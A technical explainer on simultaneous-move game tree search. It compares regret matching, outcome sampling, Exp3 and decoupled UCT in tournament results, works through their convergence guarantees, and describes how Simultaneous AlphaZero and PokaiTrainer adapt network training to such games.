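Simultaneous Move Online Outcome Sampling (SM-OOS) adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, the method behind the poker solver in the previous section. It also turns regrets into probabilities, but it estimates the regrets without a table of averages. Each simulation updates one player's regrets, alternating between the players. The updating player's moves include some random exploration, while the other player's moves always follow the current strategy. At each node on the path, SM-OOS adds the other player's current strategy to a running total. The normalised total is the strategy SM-OOS finally plays.

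The updating player's exploration distorts the sample, since the search reaches some positions more often than real play would. SM-OOS corrects for this by reweighting the result u:

W = u × x / q

Here x is the probability that the updating player's current strategy would make the later moves in the simulation, and q is the search's probability of making them. For the move the player chose at a node, let p be the current strategy's probability and s the search's probability of picking it. The regret for that move changes by (1 − p) × W / s, and the regret for every other move changes by −p × W / s.

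The small game has no later moves, so x and q are both 1. With the same sample as before (A against B, with a payoff of −1) and equal probabilities, the row player's regret changes by −1 for A and +1 for B.

This resembles the regret-matching step, but the sizes of the changes mean something different. The four joint moves are equally likely, and they change the regret for A by +2, −1, +1 and −1, an average of 0.25. This matches the true regret: when the column player tosses a coin, A earns 0.5 on average, while a row player who also tosses a coin earns 0.25. Each single update is noisy, and this one had the wrong sign, but the updates are right on average.

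In long games the noise becomes serious, because q is a product of many small probabilities. Bošanský and colleagues measured the variance of the regret estimates at the root of 13-card Goofspiel in three runs. It was about 27,000 to 33,000 for SM-OOS and about 280 to 550 for regret matching. Many simulations also had no effect at the root, because x and therefore W are 0 when exploration picks a later move that the current strategy would never make. In one set of randomly generated games, SM-OOS ran about 20,000 simulations per second, and only about 3,000 of them changed the root's regrets. Regret matching avoids this by using stored averages, which may be somewhat wrong but vary much less.

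### Matches before neural networks

Perick, St-Pierre and colleagues compared several selection rules in Tron in 2012, including Exp3. Comparisons in Goofspiel followed in 2013. In Lanctot's slides, which don't state the time per move, regret matching won 63.3% of its 13-card games against DUCT(max), 53.2% against DUCT(mix), 57.2% against Exp3 and 58.3% against online outcome sampling. An adjusted form of outcome sampling, OOS+, did as well as regret matching. Lanctot, Lisý and Winands published the work as *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games with Applications to Goofspiel* (2014). They concluded that regret matching and outcome sampling played best and that all their variants were less exploitable than UCT.

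The slides also show that a less exploitable algorithm doesn't always win more matches. In an 11-card game scored by points, a partial measure of exploitability was 4.0 for the original outcome sampling, 5.1 for DUCT(mix), 5.6 for regret matching and 7.4 for DUCT(max). Yet in the 13-card matches, outcome sampling lost to DUCT(mix) and regret matching, but not to DUCT(max).

The rankings differed in other games. In Oshi-Zumo with 50 coins, regret matching won 41.8% of its games against DUCT(max), Exp3 won 31.1%, DUCT(mix) 16.6% and outcome sampling 11.4%. Always playing the most visited move was the stronger choice here, though it was a handicap in Goofspiel. In Tron, the best rule was a decoupled version of UCB1-Tuned, which adjusts the exploration bonus to how much a move's payoffs vary. It also played its most visited move, and it won 62.3% of its games against the other variants, compared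 with 53.1% for regret matching and 35.5% for Exp3.

In Tron, Lanctot also tried removing moves with a probability below 20% from regret matching's final strategy. The modified version won 54.4% of its games against the original, but its win rate against DUCT(max) fell from 68.5% to 50.3%.

In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Variants for Simultaneous Move Games* (2014), Tak, Lanctot and Winands tested four variants on nine games and found that the variants' ranking depended strongly on the game and the opponent.

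Bošanský and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. Every program had one second per move and kept the useful part of its tree from one move to the next, and each pair played at least 1,000 matches. The table gives the percentage of matches that decoupled UCT won against each of the other rules, counting a draw as half a win. In these matches, decoupled UCT sampled its moves in proportion to visit counts and broke ties at random.

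| Game | Against regret matching | Against SM-OOS | Against Exp3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 13 cards, random prize order | 49.7 | 48.8 | 55.6 |
| Randomly generated games | 55.7 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| Tron, 13 × 13 grid | 57.0 | 70.6 | 64.8 |
| Oshi-Zumo, 50 coins | 70.3 | 72.3 | 83.0 |
| Tron with an evaluation function | 46.7 | 47.0 | 49.7 |
| Oshi-Zumo with an evaluation function | 71.1 | 75.2 | 80.5 |

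Without an evaluation function, decoupled UCT was clearly the best sampling rule in three of the four games and performed about as well as regret matching and SM-OOS in Goofspiel. In the pursuit game, which the table leaves out, decoupled UCT caught the evader in roughly 40% of matches, while SM-OOS caught evaders that didn't play randomly in fewer than 10%.

In the last two rows, all the programs estimate new positions with a hand-written evaluation function instead of random playouts, much as AlphaZero uses its network. In Oshi-Zumo, decoupled UCT with random playouts won 22.4% of its matches against a depth-limited exact solver that had the evaluation function. When it used the function too, it won 88.2%. In Tron, its win rate against the solver rose from 46.2% to 57.3%, the best of any sampling rule, but it no longer beat any of the other sampling rules. A rule's results against one opponent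 did not reliably predict its results against another.

A later study shows that a search can do little with a poor evaluation. In *Assessing Simultaneous Action Selection and Complete Information in TAG with Sushi Go!* (2021), Embring Klang, Enhörning and colleagues added Sushi Go!, a card game with simultaneous picks, to TAG, a framework for tabletop games. In 100 games among TAG's four built-in programs, one that looks one step ahead won 39%, MCTS and random play each won 21%, and a hill-climbing program won 19%.

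The framework uses a general-purpose MCTS program rather than any of the rules above, and the players' hands are hidden for the first few turns, so the result is weak evidence about SM-MCTS. The researchers blame the evaluation function, which counted only the points a player already had and ignored combinations that score later. With 100 games and four players, the gap between 21% and 19% could also easily be due to chance.

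### Why a rule without guarantees won

In small games, where exploitability can be computed exactly, decoupled UCT often did badly. After 500 seconds on a 5 × 6 Tron board, its best NashConv was 0.68, compared with 0.05 for regret matching and 0.02 for Exp3. SM-OOS converged fastest in nearly every small game. On large boards with one second per move, the ranking often reversed.

This is partly because a weakness affects match results only if an opponent happens to exploit it, and none of the programs in these tournaments modelled its opponent. Shafiei and colleagues describe how a program could do this, using counterfactual regret minimisation to exploit UCT.

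The games also reward settling quickly on a move more than mixing carefully. In Oshi-Zumo and Tron, nearly every position has an equilibrium in which each player plays a single move. Decoupled UCT soon stops spending time on moves that look bad, while Exp3 and regret matching keep exploring at a fixed rate. Exp3 did best in Oshi-Zumo with γ = 0.8, so it picked 80% of its moves at random.

This can't be the whole explanation, though. Decoupled UCT also won in the randomly generated games, where most positions need a mixture.

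The more general reason is that the guarantees apply when there are enough simulations, and these programs ran few. In 13-card Goofspiel, one second allowed about 10,000 simulations. In Oshi-Zumo, Exp3 managed about 2,500, a tenth as many as the others, because it needs more computation per move. Real-time games can allow even fewer. Perick and colleagues, who gave their Tron programs 100 milliseconds per turn, estimated that programs for such games run several orders of magnitude fewer simulations than Go programs. With so few simulations, a rule that quickly finds roughly the right answer can beat one that would eventually find the exact answer. When Bošanský and colleagues allowed five seconds instead of one, the differences between the sampling rules shrank.

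Decoupled UCT also benefited from tuning. The researchers chose the exploration setting separately for each game, and the best values of C for Decoupled UCT ranged from 0.4 to 2. In Oshi-Zumo with the evaluation function, its average win rate against a fixed set of opponents was 81.0% with C = 0.8 and 68.5% with C = 0.4. The best settings for regret matching and SM-OOS stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 in every game, so regret matching is the safer choice when there is no time to tune.

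## Does simultaneous-move tree search find an equilibrium?

Some versions of SM-MCTS provably get close to an equilibrium with unlimited simulations, but the proofs require far more simulations than a program has time to run. Decoupled UCT has no such guarantee. The proofs all depend on regret, the quantity that regret matching tracks.

### Hannan consistency

A player's regret is the payoff the best single move, played every round, would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus the payoff the player received. Suppose the players repeat the small game for ten rounds. The column player plays A six times and B four times, and the row player earns 1 in total. Always playing A would have earned 6 × 2 − 4 = 8, and always playing B would have earned −2. The row player's regret is 8 − 1 = 7, or 0.7 per round.

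A selection rule is Hannan consistent if its average regret falls to zero in the long run, whatever the opponent does. If the average regret only falls to some small number ε or below, the rule is ε-Hannan consistent. Regret matching and Exp3 have this weaker property because they explore by picking moves at random in a share γ of the simulations. With payoffs scaled to a range of width one, this adds at most γ to the long-run average regret.

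Decoupled UCT isn't Hannan consistent. When it cycles in rock-paper-scissors, each player averages 50 points, but always playing rock would have averaged 58.3, so the average regret stays at 8.3 however long the search runs.

A deterministic selection rule cannot be Hannan consistent in the small game. An opponent who knows the rule can predict the row player's move and always pick the other one, holding the row player to −1. The value of the game is 0.2, so against any mixture of opponent moves, either always playing A or always playing B would have earned at least 0.2 on average. The average regret is therefore at least 1.2. A decoupled version of AlphaZero's formula always takes the highest score, so it is not Hannan consistent either.

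### Why small regret leads to an equilibrium

Suppose both players' average regret in a zero-sum matrix game is at most ε, and let g be the row player's average payoff. Each player's average strategy is the share of rounds in which they chose each move.

- The row player's regret is at most ε, so no row earns more than g + ε against the column player's average strategy.
- The column player's regret is at most ε, so no column holds the row player's average strategy below g − ε.

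The gap between these two numbers is NashConv, the total the players could gain by deviating, and it is at most 2ε. With average regrets of 0.05, for example, neither player can gain more than 0.1 by deviating. Lisý and colleagues give a bound of 4ε because they bound each player's distance from the game's value separately and then double it. Becker and Sunberg use the tighter 2ε.

The argument applies only to average strategies. The strategy from the last simulation may be very exploitable, as the early swings of regret matching showed.

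### How quickly regret shrinks

For regret matching there is an explicit bound:

average regret ≤ payoff range × √(number of moves) / √(iterations)

The bound comes from limiting how fast the sum of the squared positive regrets can grow. Regret matching plays moves in proportion to their positive regrets, so the new regrets, weighted by the old positive ones, add up to zero. The sum of squares can then grow only through the squares of the new regrets, which add at most (payoff range)² per move in each iteration. After T iterations with K moves, it is at most K × T × (payoff range)². No single regret can exceed the square root of that, and dividing by T gives the bound.

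With payoffs from −1 to 1, three moves and 50 iterations, the bound is 2 × √3 / √50 ≈ 0.49, so NashConv could be as high as 0.98. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors with the same payoffs, a player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, so a limit of 0.98 barely rules out that strategy. These numbers are realistic, since Becker and Sunberg gave each search 50 simulations in their matches, in games with three moves per player. Lowering the bound to 0.05 takes 4,800 iterations, and lowering it to 0.01 takes 120,000.

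Those iterations all have to happen at the same node. In 13-card Goofspiel, a program could run 10,000 simulations in one second, which gives a bound of about 0.07 at the root if the payoff is a win, a draw or a loss. If the simulations spread evenly over the 169 pairs of first bids, each position after the first round gets about 59 of them, and its bound is about 0.9.

This bound is a worst case, and actual regret is often much smaller. But the bound also assumes that the program is told what every move would have earned, and Kovařík and Lisý note that the known proof gives an exact finite-time bound only in that case. A tree search gets one result per simulation and has to estimate the rest.

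### From one matrix game to a tree

In a tree, the payoffs at a node come from nodes below it whose strategies are still changing, so the search at that node is in effect solving a matrix game whose payoffs also change.

Lisý and colleagues dealt with this in 2013 by working up from the bottom of the tree. The last decisions have fixed payoffs, so the average payoff of two ε-Hannan-consistent players eventually comes within ε of the value there. One level up, the entries of the table are then off by at most about ε. The players' own regret adds another ε, so their average payoff is eventually within 2ε of the true value. With d decisions left, the error is at most about dε.

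The proof needs two more conditions. First, the selection rule must keep trying every joint move forever, or the search might never find the value of some node. Forced exploration ensures this. Second, each node must return the average of its results so far to its parent, whereas ordinary SM-MCTS returns the latest result.

In the two-round version of the small game, suppose the second round returns −1, 2, −1 and 1 in its first four visits. Ordinary SM-MCTS passes these numbers to the root unchanged. With averaging, the root receives the running means −1, 0.5, 0 and 0.25, which over time settle near the second round's value of 0.2.

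Kovařík and Lisý (*Machine Learning*, 2020) changed this scheme slightly. In their version, SM-MCTS-A, a node updates its selection rule with the child's average but still passes the latest raw result up the tree. This avoids taking averages of averages at every level, and it converged faster in practice.

SM-MCTS-A provably converges to within 2D(D + 1)ε of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that its strategies are near equilibrium from every position in the tree, including positions that good play would never reach. Here D is the largest number of decisions in a game, payoffs have a range of width one, and ε is the long-run regret, which equals the exploration rate if exploration is the only source of regret.

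The factor comes from adding up the most a player can gain by deviating at each level, which is 2ε at the last decision, 4ε at the one before it, and so on up to 2Dε at the root. The total is D(D + 1)ε for one player and 2D(D + 1)ε for both. The 2013 paper gave 2D²ε, but its sum uses 2(D − 1)ε for the gain at the root where its own argument gives 2Dε, so the later figure is correct.

With D = 5 and e = 0.01, the guarantee is 2 × 5 × 6 × 0.01 = 0.6. This is weak, because no one can gain more than 1 when payoffs span a range of 1. With e = 0.05, the guarantee is 3, which rules out nothing. Regret matching played best in the previous section's matches with exploration rates between 0.1 and 0.3, and even at 0.1 the guarantee rules out nothing for a game with two decisions.

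In theory, a search that uses a Hannan-consistent rule can get arbitrarily close to an exact equilibrium if it lowers the exploration rate over time, with each player exploring with probability 1/√t on visit t. Both players then explore at once with probability 1/t. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the search still tries every joint move infinitely often, but the share of visits used for exploration goes to zero.

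The factor of 2D(D + 1) may be larger than necessary, but some dependence on depth is unavoidable. Kovařík and Lisý show this with a one-player game in which each step offers three moves: continue, stop for a prize slightly below 1, or get nothing. Continuing to the end gives a prize of 1. A search that explores at rate e gets nothing in e/3 of its visits to each step, which makes continuing look worse than it is, and the prizes can be set so that the search stops at once. It then loses about eD/3, and subtracting the exploration from its final strategy doesn't remove this loss. Kovařík and Lisý suspect that the true worst case grows in proportion to D instead of D², but leave this open.

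### How ordinary SM-MCTS can fail

Kovařík and Lisý proved that Hannan consistency is not enough to guarantee that the search finds an equilibrium if it passes raw results up the tree instead of averages, as most programs do.

In the counterexample, the row player first chooses alone whether to stop and get 0 or enter a second position, where the two players play matching pennies. Each picks a side of a coin, and the row player gets 1 if the sides match and 0 if they don't. Matching pennies is worth 0.5 to the row player, who should therefore always enter.

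Suppose the two players in matching pennies fall into a pattern in which the results alternate between 1 and 0. Each of them uses both sides equally often, so neither has any regret. At the root, the row player repeats a cycle of four moves:

| Visit to the root | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | Enter | Stop | Stop | Enter |
| Payoff received | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payoff if the row player had entered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

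The last row shows the cause of the failure. Matching pennies advances only when it is visited, so after visit 1 its next result stays 0 until the row player enters again. Entering on visit 2, 3 or 4 would have produced that same 0. The row player averages 0.25, and always entering also seems to average 0.25, so the regret at the root is zero, even though always entering would actually average 0.5.

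Fixed patterns like these are easy to exploit, so on their own they aren't Hannan consistent. Kovařík and Lisý solved this by having each player occasionally test whether the other is still following the pattern, and switch to a standard rule if not. The resulting rules have low regret against any opponent, but when they play each other they settle into the bad cycle. The example is artificial, but it shows that no proof that ordinary SM-MCTS finds an equilibrium can rely on Hannan consistency alone.

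The example does not work with averaging, because the average result of matching pennies approaches 0.5 regardless of when the visits occur. The row player then has clear regret for stopping. Counterfactual regret minimisation also avoids the problem, since it accounts for every position in every iteration, including those that the current play skips.

Kovařík and Lisý also found a condition, called unbiased payoff observations, under which ordinary SM-MCTS does converge. It requires two averages of the results returned by a joint move to end up within ε of each other, for every joint move at every node. The plain average counts each result once. The weighted average counts each result once for every visit on which it was the next to be returned and the opponent chose their part of the joint move. In the counterexample, the results are 1, 0, 1, 0 and the weights are 1, 3, 1, 3, so the plain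 average is 0.5 and the weighted average is 0.25.

A selection rule that meets this condition, is ε-Hannan consistent and keeps exploring brings ordinary SM-MCTS to within (12(2^D − 1) − 8D)ε of an equilibrium. This grows much faster with depth than the guarantee for SM-MCTS-A:

| Decisions in the game (D) | SM-MCTS-A, ε = 0.01 | Ordinary SM-MCTS with the extra condition, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
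| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 3.32 (empty) |

Kovařík and Lisý couldn't prove that regret matching or Exp3 meets the condition, so they measured the gap between the two averages. In runs of up to 100 million iterations on four kinds of game, the gap at the root eventually went to zero for both rules, and faster with more exploration. The results were less clear in four-card Goofspiel with an exploration rate of only 0.001, where the gap was still above 0.001 after a billion iterations for joint moves that both players chose almost only when exploring. The search plays these joint moves so rarely that they have little effect on the result.

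### What happened in experiments

Lisý and colleagues tested regret matching with and without averaging on randomly generated games with payoffs between 0 and 1. They ran the search 100 times on each of 100 games per size. Both versions approached an equilibrium. The version with averaging was slightly slower, and the difference grew with depth.

They also looked for difficult games by running 1,000 iterations of regret matching, with an exploration rate of 0.05, on every game with two decisions, two moves per player and payoffs of 0, 0.5 or 1. For each version of the search, they took the game with the highest exploitability and continued for a million iterations. The exploitability of the first player's strategy fell to 0.0119 in one game and 0.0367 in the other, whether or not the search averaged. By the argument behind the later theorem, it could have been as high as 0.3.

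These two numbers are exactly what an optimal player would lose by making 5% of their moves at random. The search therefore found the equilibrium, and all of the remaining error came from leaving the exploration in the final strategy. Exp3 seemed to be converging to the same values but hadn't quite reached them in one of the games. The versions without averaging, which the 2013 theorem doesn't cover, also converged, always a little faster.

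The 2020 experiments used small versions of Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo, random games, and a game designed to mislead MCTS into stopping early. Kovařík and Lisý subtracted exploration from all the final strategies. Ordinary SM-MCTS and SM-MCTS-A again came equally close to equilibrium. With Exp3, SM-MCTS-A needed up to ten times as many iterations as SM-MCTS in the misleading game, while with regret matching the two were almost equally fast in the other games. Even with an exploration rate of 0.4 in games of depth five, the search often found the exact equilibrium, especially when the equilibrium didn't require mixed strategies.

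The weakest results came from random games with three moves per player, where Exp3 explored at a rate of 0.2. At depth six, the two players' exploitabilities still added up to about 0.25 on average. It is hard to tell how bad that is. The 2015 version of the paper describes payoffs between 0 and 1, which would make 0.25 a large error, but the later version gives the same figure and describes payoffs between −6 and 6.

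Kovařík and Lisý recommend ordinary SM-MCTS for practical use because it is faster. Becker and Sunberg chose averaging because their guarantees build on the theorem for SM-MCTS-A. With regret matching, the choice seems to matter little, because averaging requires few extra iterations and no one has reported a natural game in which leaving it out prevents convergence.

### What the theorems leave out

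The theorems describe what happens after the search has built the whole tree and visited every node many times. A game in which each player chooses among three moves five times has 7,381 matrix games, so AlphaZero's 800 simulations couldn't visit each of them even once.

The 2015 version of Kovařík and Lisý's paper estimates how long convergence could take. For a game with two decisions and two moves per player, with ε and the exploration rate both set to 0.01, the bound guarantees, with high probability, an equilibrium to within 0.24 after about 665,000 times as many iterations as a single node needs to bring its regret below 0.01. For deeper games, the guaranteed error shrinks roughly like 1/T^(2/D²), where T is the number of iterations and D is the depth. With D = 5, halving the error would take about 5,800 times as many iterations. Convergence was far faster in the experiments, and Kovařík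 and Lisý call the estimate overly pessimistic. The 2020 version says that there is still no practically useful bound on the speed of convergence.

The theorems also assume that the payoffs at the bottom of the tree are real game results. An AlphaZero-style search stops at a limited depth and uses the network's value estimates there instead. The guarantee therefore applies to a shortened game with those estimates as payoffs, and an equilibrium of that game may be a poor strategy in the full game if the estimates are inaccurate.

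Becker and Sunberg extend the SM-MCTS-A theorem to a regret-matching search that starts from regrets predicted by a network. The search treats these predictions as the result of a fixed number of earlier iterations. Bad predictions can slow the search down but can't change what it converges to, because the real iterations eventually outweigh them. The guarantee still assumes unlimited search, and the error bound for the full training loop assumes that the search at nearly every position has run long enough.

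Finally, the proofs need two players with opposite payoffs. Without that condition, low regret doesn't guarantee that the players' average strategies form an equilibrium. Suppose two partners each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if their choices differ. If they alternate in step between A and B, each averages 1.5. Always playing A would have earned 1 and always playing B would have earned 0.5, so neither has any regret. But each partner's average strategy is to play A half the time and B half the time. If they follow these strategies independently, each averages only 0.75, and either could raise that to 1 by always playing A.

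## How are the neural network and the self-play training changed?

With 50 simulations per move, a simultaneous-move search is too short for its convergence guarantees to mean much, so it needs a good starting point. In AlphaZero the network provides one, but when both players move at once, the network must output a separate policy for each player. Training also needs new targets, because visit counts can be misleading in these games and the result of a single game depends partly on which moves the players happened to sample.

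Simultaneous AlphaZero, by Becker and Sunberg of the University of Colorado Boulder, adapts AlphaZero's whole training loop to simultaneous-move games. The first version appeared in December 2025, and a revised version, released by August 2026, uses a different search and different training targets. Both versions are for two-player zero-sum games in which, from any given position, a joint move always leads to the same next position.

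### The December 2025 version

The network takes a position as input and outputs a policy for each player and a value for the row player. The column player's value is the negative of the row player's. The value output is a probability distribution over bins covering the range of possible payoffs, and the program uses the average as the value. Becker and Sunberg found that this made the values more reliable for guiding the search.

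At every node, the search keeps a table with one entry per joint move, equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next position. To pick a joint move, it adds an exploration bonus to each entry:

bonus = c × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this joint move)

The bonus is the same as AlphaZero's, but with joint moves in place of single moves. A joint move's prior is the product of the probabilities that the two policies give its moves. If the network gives the row player's A a probability of 0.8 and the column player's B a probability of 0.3, A against B has a prior of 0.24. Each player adds the bonuses to their own payoffs, solves the resulting matrix game, and draws a move from the solution.

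Take the small game from the earlier sections, with the correct payoffs in the table, equal priors of 0.25 and c = 1. Suppose that after nine simulations A against A has had five visits, each of the two mismatches has had two, and B against B has had none. B against B gets a bonus of 0.25 × 3 / 1 = 0.75, A against A gets 0.125, and the mismatches get 0.25 each. The row player's table becomes:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
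|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 2.125 | −0.75 |
| Row plays B | −0.75 | 1.75 |

When the row player solves its table, it plays A about 47% of the time instead of 40%. The column player, solving its own table, plays A about 32% of the time. So the large bonus on B against B makes the column player choose B more often and the row player choose B less often. In chess, a bonus only makes a move more attractive. Here the row player has to mix its moves so that the column player is indifferent between A and B, and a better payoff for matching on B means the row player can do this while playing B less often. The method comes from a 2021 paper by O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, who designed it for matrix games in which a player learns only the payoff of the joint move just played.

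The program solves these tables with a few rounds of regret matching. An exact solver would be too slow to run at every node, and it often returns a single move, which makes sense only if the table's entries are exact.

When a simulation returns, the program writes the new value into the table, solves the table again without the bonuses, and passes the solution's value up the tree. AlphaZero passes up averages instead.

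At the root, the solution without bonuses gives a mixed strategy for each player. The players draw their actual moves from these strategies, which also become the targets for the two policy outputs. The value target is the discounted sum of the rewards that the row player went on to receive in that game.

### The revised version

The revised search drops the bonus and picks moves by regret matching, with averaging as in SM-MCTS-A so that Kovařík and Lisý's convergence result still applies. For each player, the network now predicts the average strategy that a search would end with and the average regret of each move. Both predictions have precedents in methods for hidden-information games. As *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes, Deep CFR trains a network to approximate the table of regrets, and neural fictitious self-play trains one to predict an average strategy.

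A strategy alone isn't enough to resume a search. Regrets of 1 for move A and 0.5 for move B lead to playing A two-thirds of the time, and so do regrets of 10 and 5. But if the next simulation adds 2 to the regret for B, the probability of A drops to 29% in the first case and only to 59% in the second. The network predicts regrets per iteration, and the program multiplies them by the number of earlier iterations that the prediction should count for.

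Suppose a prediction counts for 10 iterations at the root of the small game. The network predicts that both players' average strategies play A 40% of the time. It predicts average regrets of 0.1 for A and 0.05 for B for the row player, and 0.05 for both moves for the column player. The row player's regrets then start at 1 and 0.5, the strategy totals start at 4 and 6, and the four joint moves share 10 visits that never happened. A against B, for example, has 10 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.4 of them. One simulation goes like this:

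1. Regret matching gives the row player A with probability 67% and the column player A with probability 50%. With an exploration rate of 0.1, the row player's 67% becomes 65%. Suppose the draw is A for the row player and B for the column player.
2. The search moves to the next position and repeats step 1 there, until it reaches the end of the game, its depth limit or a position that isn't in the tree yet. It adds a new position by running the network on every position that could follow it, which fills in its table.
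3. The root receives the reward plus the discounted average of the results at the next position. Say this comes to −1.
4. The search mixes the new result into the entry for A against B. The old value counts as 2.4 visits, so the entry moves 1/3.4 of the way towards the new one.
5. B against B would have paid 1, so the row player's regret for B rises by 2, to 2.5. The column player's regret for A falls by 3, because A would have lost 2 instead of winning 1.
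6. The search adds the row player's 67% and 33% to the strategy totals, which become 4.67 and 6.33. The average strategy is now 42% A.

In the next simulation, the row player would choose A 29% of the time before exploration. The average is useful because it has barely changed.

### One round of training

The training procedure doesn't use this warm start. Every node in a training search starts with zero regret and no visits, so only the network's values guide the search. Becker and Sunberg use the learned regrets and strategies when the finished system plays. This keeps errors in the predicted regrets from affecting the next network's training targets, but it makes the training searches weaker than they could be with the same number of simulations.

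Each round starts with an empty dataset. The program plays a batch of games against itself, and at each position it runs a search and stores three kinds of target:

- **Value:** the average payoff that the root received during the search.
- **Policy:** each player's average strategy at the root.
- **Regret:** each player's total regret for each move, divided by the number of visits.

Both players then draw a move from their average strategy, or sometimes pick one uniformly at random, and the game continues. After the batch, the network trains on the stored positions. The next round's games use a running average of the weights, which moves part of the way towards the new weights after each round. This limits how much a single bad round can change the self-play games.

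AlphaZero can't label a position with its value until the game ends, but here all the training targets are ready once the search at that position finishes.

### Why the policy learns an average strategy

AlphaZero's policy target is the share of visits that each move received. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the general formula, which raises each visit count to a power before computing the shares, to sharpen or flatten the distribution. This target works in chess because the visits concentrate on the best move.

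In a simultaneous-move game, the search draws each move at random from a probability distribution. Even if it played A with probability 40% in every simulation, the share of visits to A after 50 simulations would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The program has the exact probabilities it drew from, so it can avoid this noise by adding them up instead of counting visits. Visit counts also include moves made only to explore. With three moves and an exploration rate of 0.1, a move that should never be played still gets about 3% of the visits.

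The strategy from the last simulation would be an even worse target, because it can swing from 67% to 29% in one step. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* recommends regret matching's current strategy against a fixed opponent and its average strategy in self-play. A fixed opponent has one best response, which the current strategy approaches, whereas in self-play both players' strategies keep changing.

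The strongest evidence that the difference matters comes from Pokémon. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) presents a self-play search system for the game's official doubles format, in which both players secretly choose actions for two Pokémon at a time, some information stays hidden, and luck plays a large part. At each decision, the program solves a matrix game with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) and plays from the average strategy. When Yu replaced this solver with decoupled UCT, kept the same network, and allowed ten times as many iterations, the two programs were about equal, with decoupled UCT winning 51.7% of 2,048 games.

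Yu also tested both against an opponent who could read the program's move probabilities, though not the move it actually drew, and who chose the best reply according to the program's own payoff tables. These are the percentages of games that this opponent won, with 256 games per entry:

| How the program chose its move | CFR's average strategy | Decoupled UCT's visit counts |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable move | 77.7 | 74.6 |
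| Probabilities squared and rescaled | 52.3 | 72.7 |
| The full mixture | 49.6 | 83.6 |

The opponent gained nothing from knowing CFR's full mixture. With decoupled UCT, playing the full mixture was the worst choice. Only about a fifth of the visits went to the most visited move, so the program often played moves that a prepared opponent could exploit. Yu changed only the solver used during play and didn't retrain the network on visit counts, but a network trained to copy decoupled UCT's counts would learn an exploitable mixture.

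### Training the value on results or on the search

The December version trains its value output on what actually happened in the game, as AlphaZero does, and the revised version trains it on the root's average payoff. Game results are noisy when both players randomise. At the equilibrium of the small game, the row player averages 0.2, but the result is always 2, 1 or −1, and its standard deviation is 1.2. An average of 50 independent results would have a standard deviation of about 0.17. (The payoffs in a search aren't fully independent, since the strategies keep adjusting to each other.)

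The root's average includes the poor strategies from early in the search, as well as exploration. With a depth of 5, an exploration rate of 0.05 and payoffs spanning a range of 1, exploration can leave an error of up to 0.25 however long the search runs. The average also depends on the network's estimates at the edge of the tree. If those estimates are too high, the training targets will be too high, and the next network will learn the same mistake.

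Yu makes this argument for combining the two kinds of target. In PokaiTrainer, the value target for a position that came up in a game is the average of the search's value and the game's result. After two rounds of training without the result, the program won half of 512 games against the standard version, but its values correlated less with game results (0.64 instead of 0.78). Yu also retrained the value output of a network from late in training on results alone, and that version won 49.2% of its games. So the choice of target made little difference to playing strength, at least over a few rounds and in tests that could miss a difference of several percentage points.

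PokaiTrainer also trains on positions inside the search tree, which the search has already evaluated, while Simultaneous AlphaZero trains only on the root. Even after all these changes, PokaiTrainer's value network was still too optimistic early in the game. Yu suspects that luck makes each game's result too noisy a training label.

### How much the network's errors matter

With a discount of γ = 0.9 and D = 5, Becker and Sunberg's γ^D bound from earlier means that a worst error of 0.10 at the leaves becomes at most 0.059 at the root.

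This applies only to a tree that is complete down to depth D, and 50 simulations add only about 50 matrix games. With three moves per player, two complete levels take 10 matrix games and three take 91, so the search can complete only two. With the same discount, it is therefore guaranteed at best to multiply the error by 0.9² = 0.81, which reduces the error of 0.10 only to 0.081.

Errors also build up over training, because each network learns from searches that relied on the previous one. If the search adds an error of at most 0.02 per round and the network's fit adds at most 0.03, then with D = 5 and γ = 0.9 the value error eventually settles at no more than 0.05 / (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 0.12. This bound assumes that both limits hold at every position, including positions that never appeared in training.

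Becker and Sunberg also bound the average error over a distribution of positions, which is closer to what training controls, but the bound's conditions are very hard to meet. It requires γ^D times a constant to be below 1. The constant adds up, over every sequence of D joint moves, how much that sequence concentrates play on positions that are rare in the training data. With squared error, nine joint moves, D = 5 and γ = 0.9, the constant is at least 9^2.5 = 243, so the product is at least about 143. Each extra level of search multiplies this minimum by 2.7. The condition can hold only for loss functions that penalize large errors far more heavily than squared error does.

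### How much a bad warm start can cost

The regret-transfer bound has two parts. The first is the ordinary regret-matching bound from the previous section, with the transferred iterations counted as if they had been run. The second is a penalty for errors in the transfer. It equals the transferred share of all iterations multiplied by the sum of the error in the predicted regrets and twice the largest change in any payoff since the network learned those regrets. The payoff change is doubled because a regret is the difference between two payoffs, and both may have changed.

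With payoffs from −1 to 1, three moves and 50 new iterations, the bound without transfer is 0.49. If the transferred regrets count for another 50 iterations, the first part of the bound falls to 0.35. The penalty is half the error because the transfer makes up half of the total iterations, so the warm start improves the bound only if the error is below about 0.29. Even with perfect predictions, a payoff shift of 0.14 would be enough to cancel the benefit.

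Errors in the predicted average strategy add to this. In the same example, if every predicted probability is off by 0.05, the bound on NashConv rises by up to 0.3. The transferred regrets must also be no larger than real regret matching could have built up in that many iterations. Otherwise, the new search might spend all its time undoing them.

### What the theory leaves out

The bound on the training loop applies to a procedure that draws its training positions independently from one fixed distribution. Becker and Sunberg point out that their system gets its positions from self-play instead. Successive positions in a game resemble each other, and the mix of positions changes as the players improve. The theory does not rule out a network that becomes accurate on the positions its own games reach and stays poor elsewhere. This is a danger in games with mixed strategies, since an opponent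 may steer towards the neglected positions.

The theorem on the training loop also gives no way to tell how long each search has to run. The regret-transfer bound, like the ordinary one, assumes that each player learns what every move would have earned, but the real search has to estimate this. The guarantees therefore explain why the design is reasonable, but evidence that it works with 50 simulations has to come from experiments.

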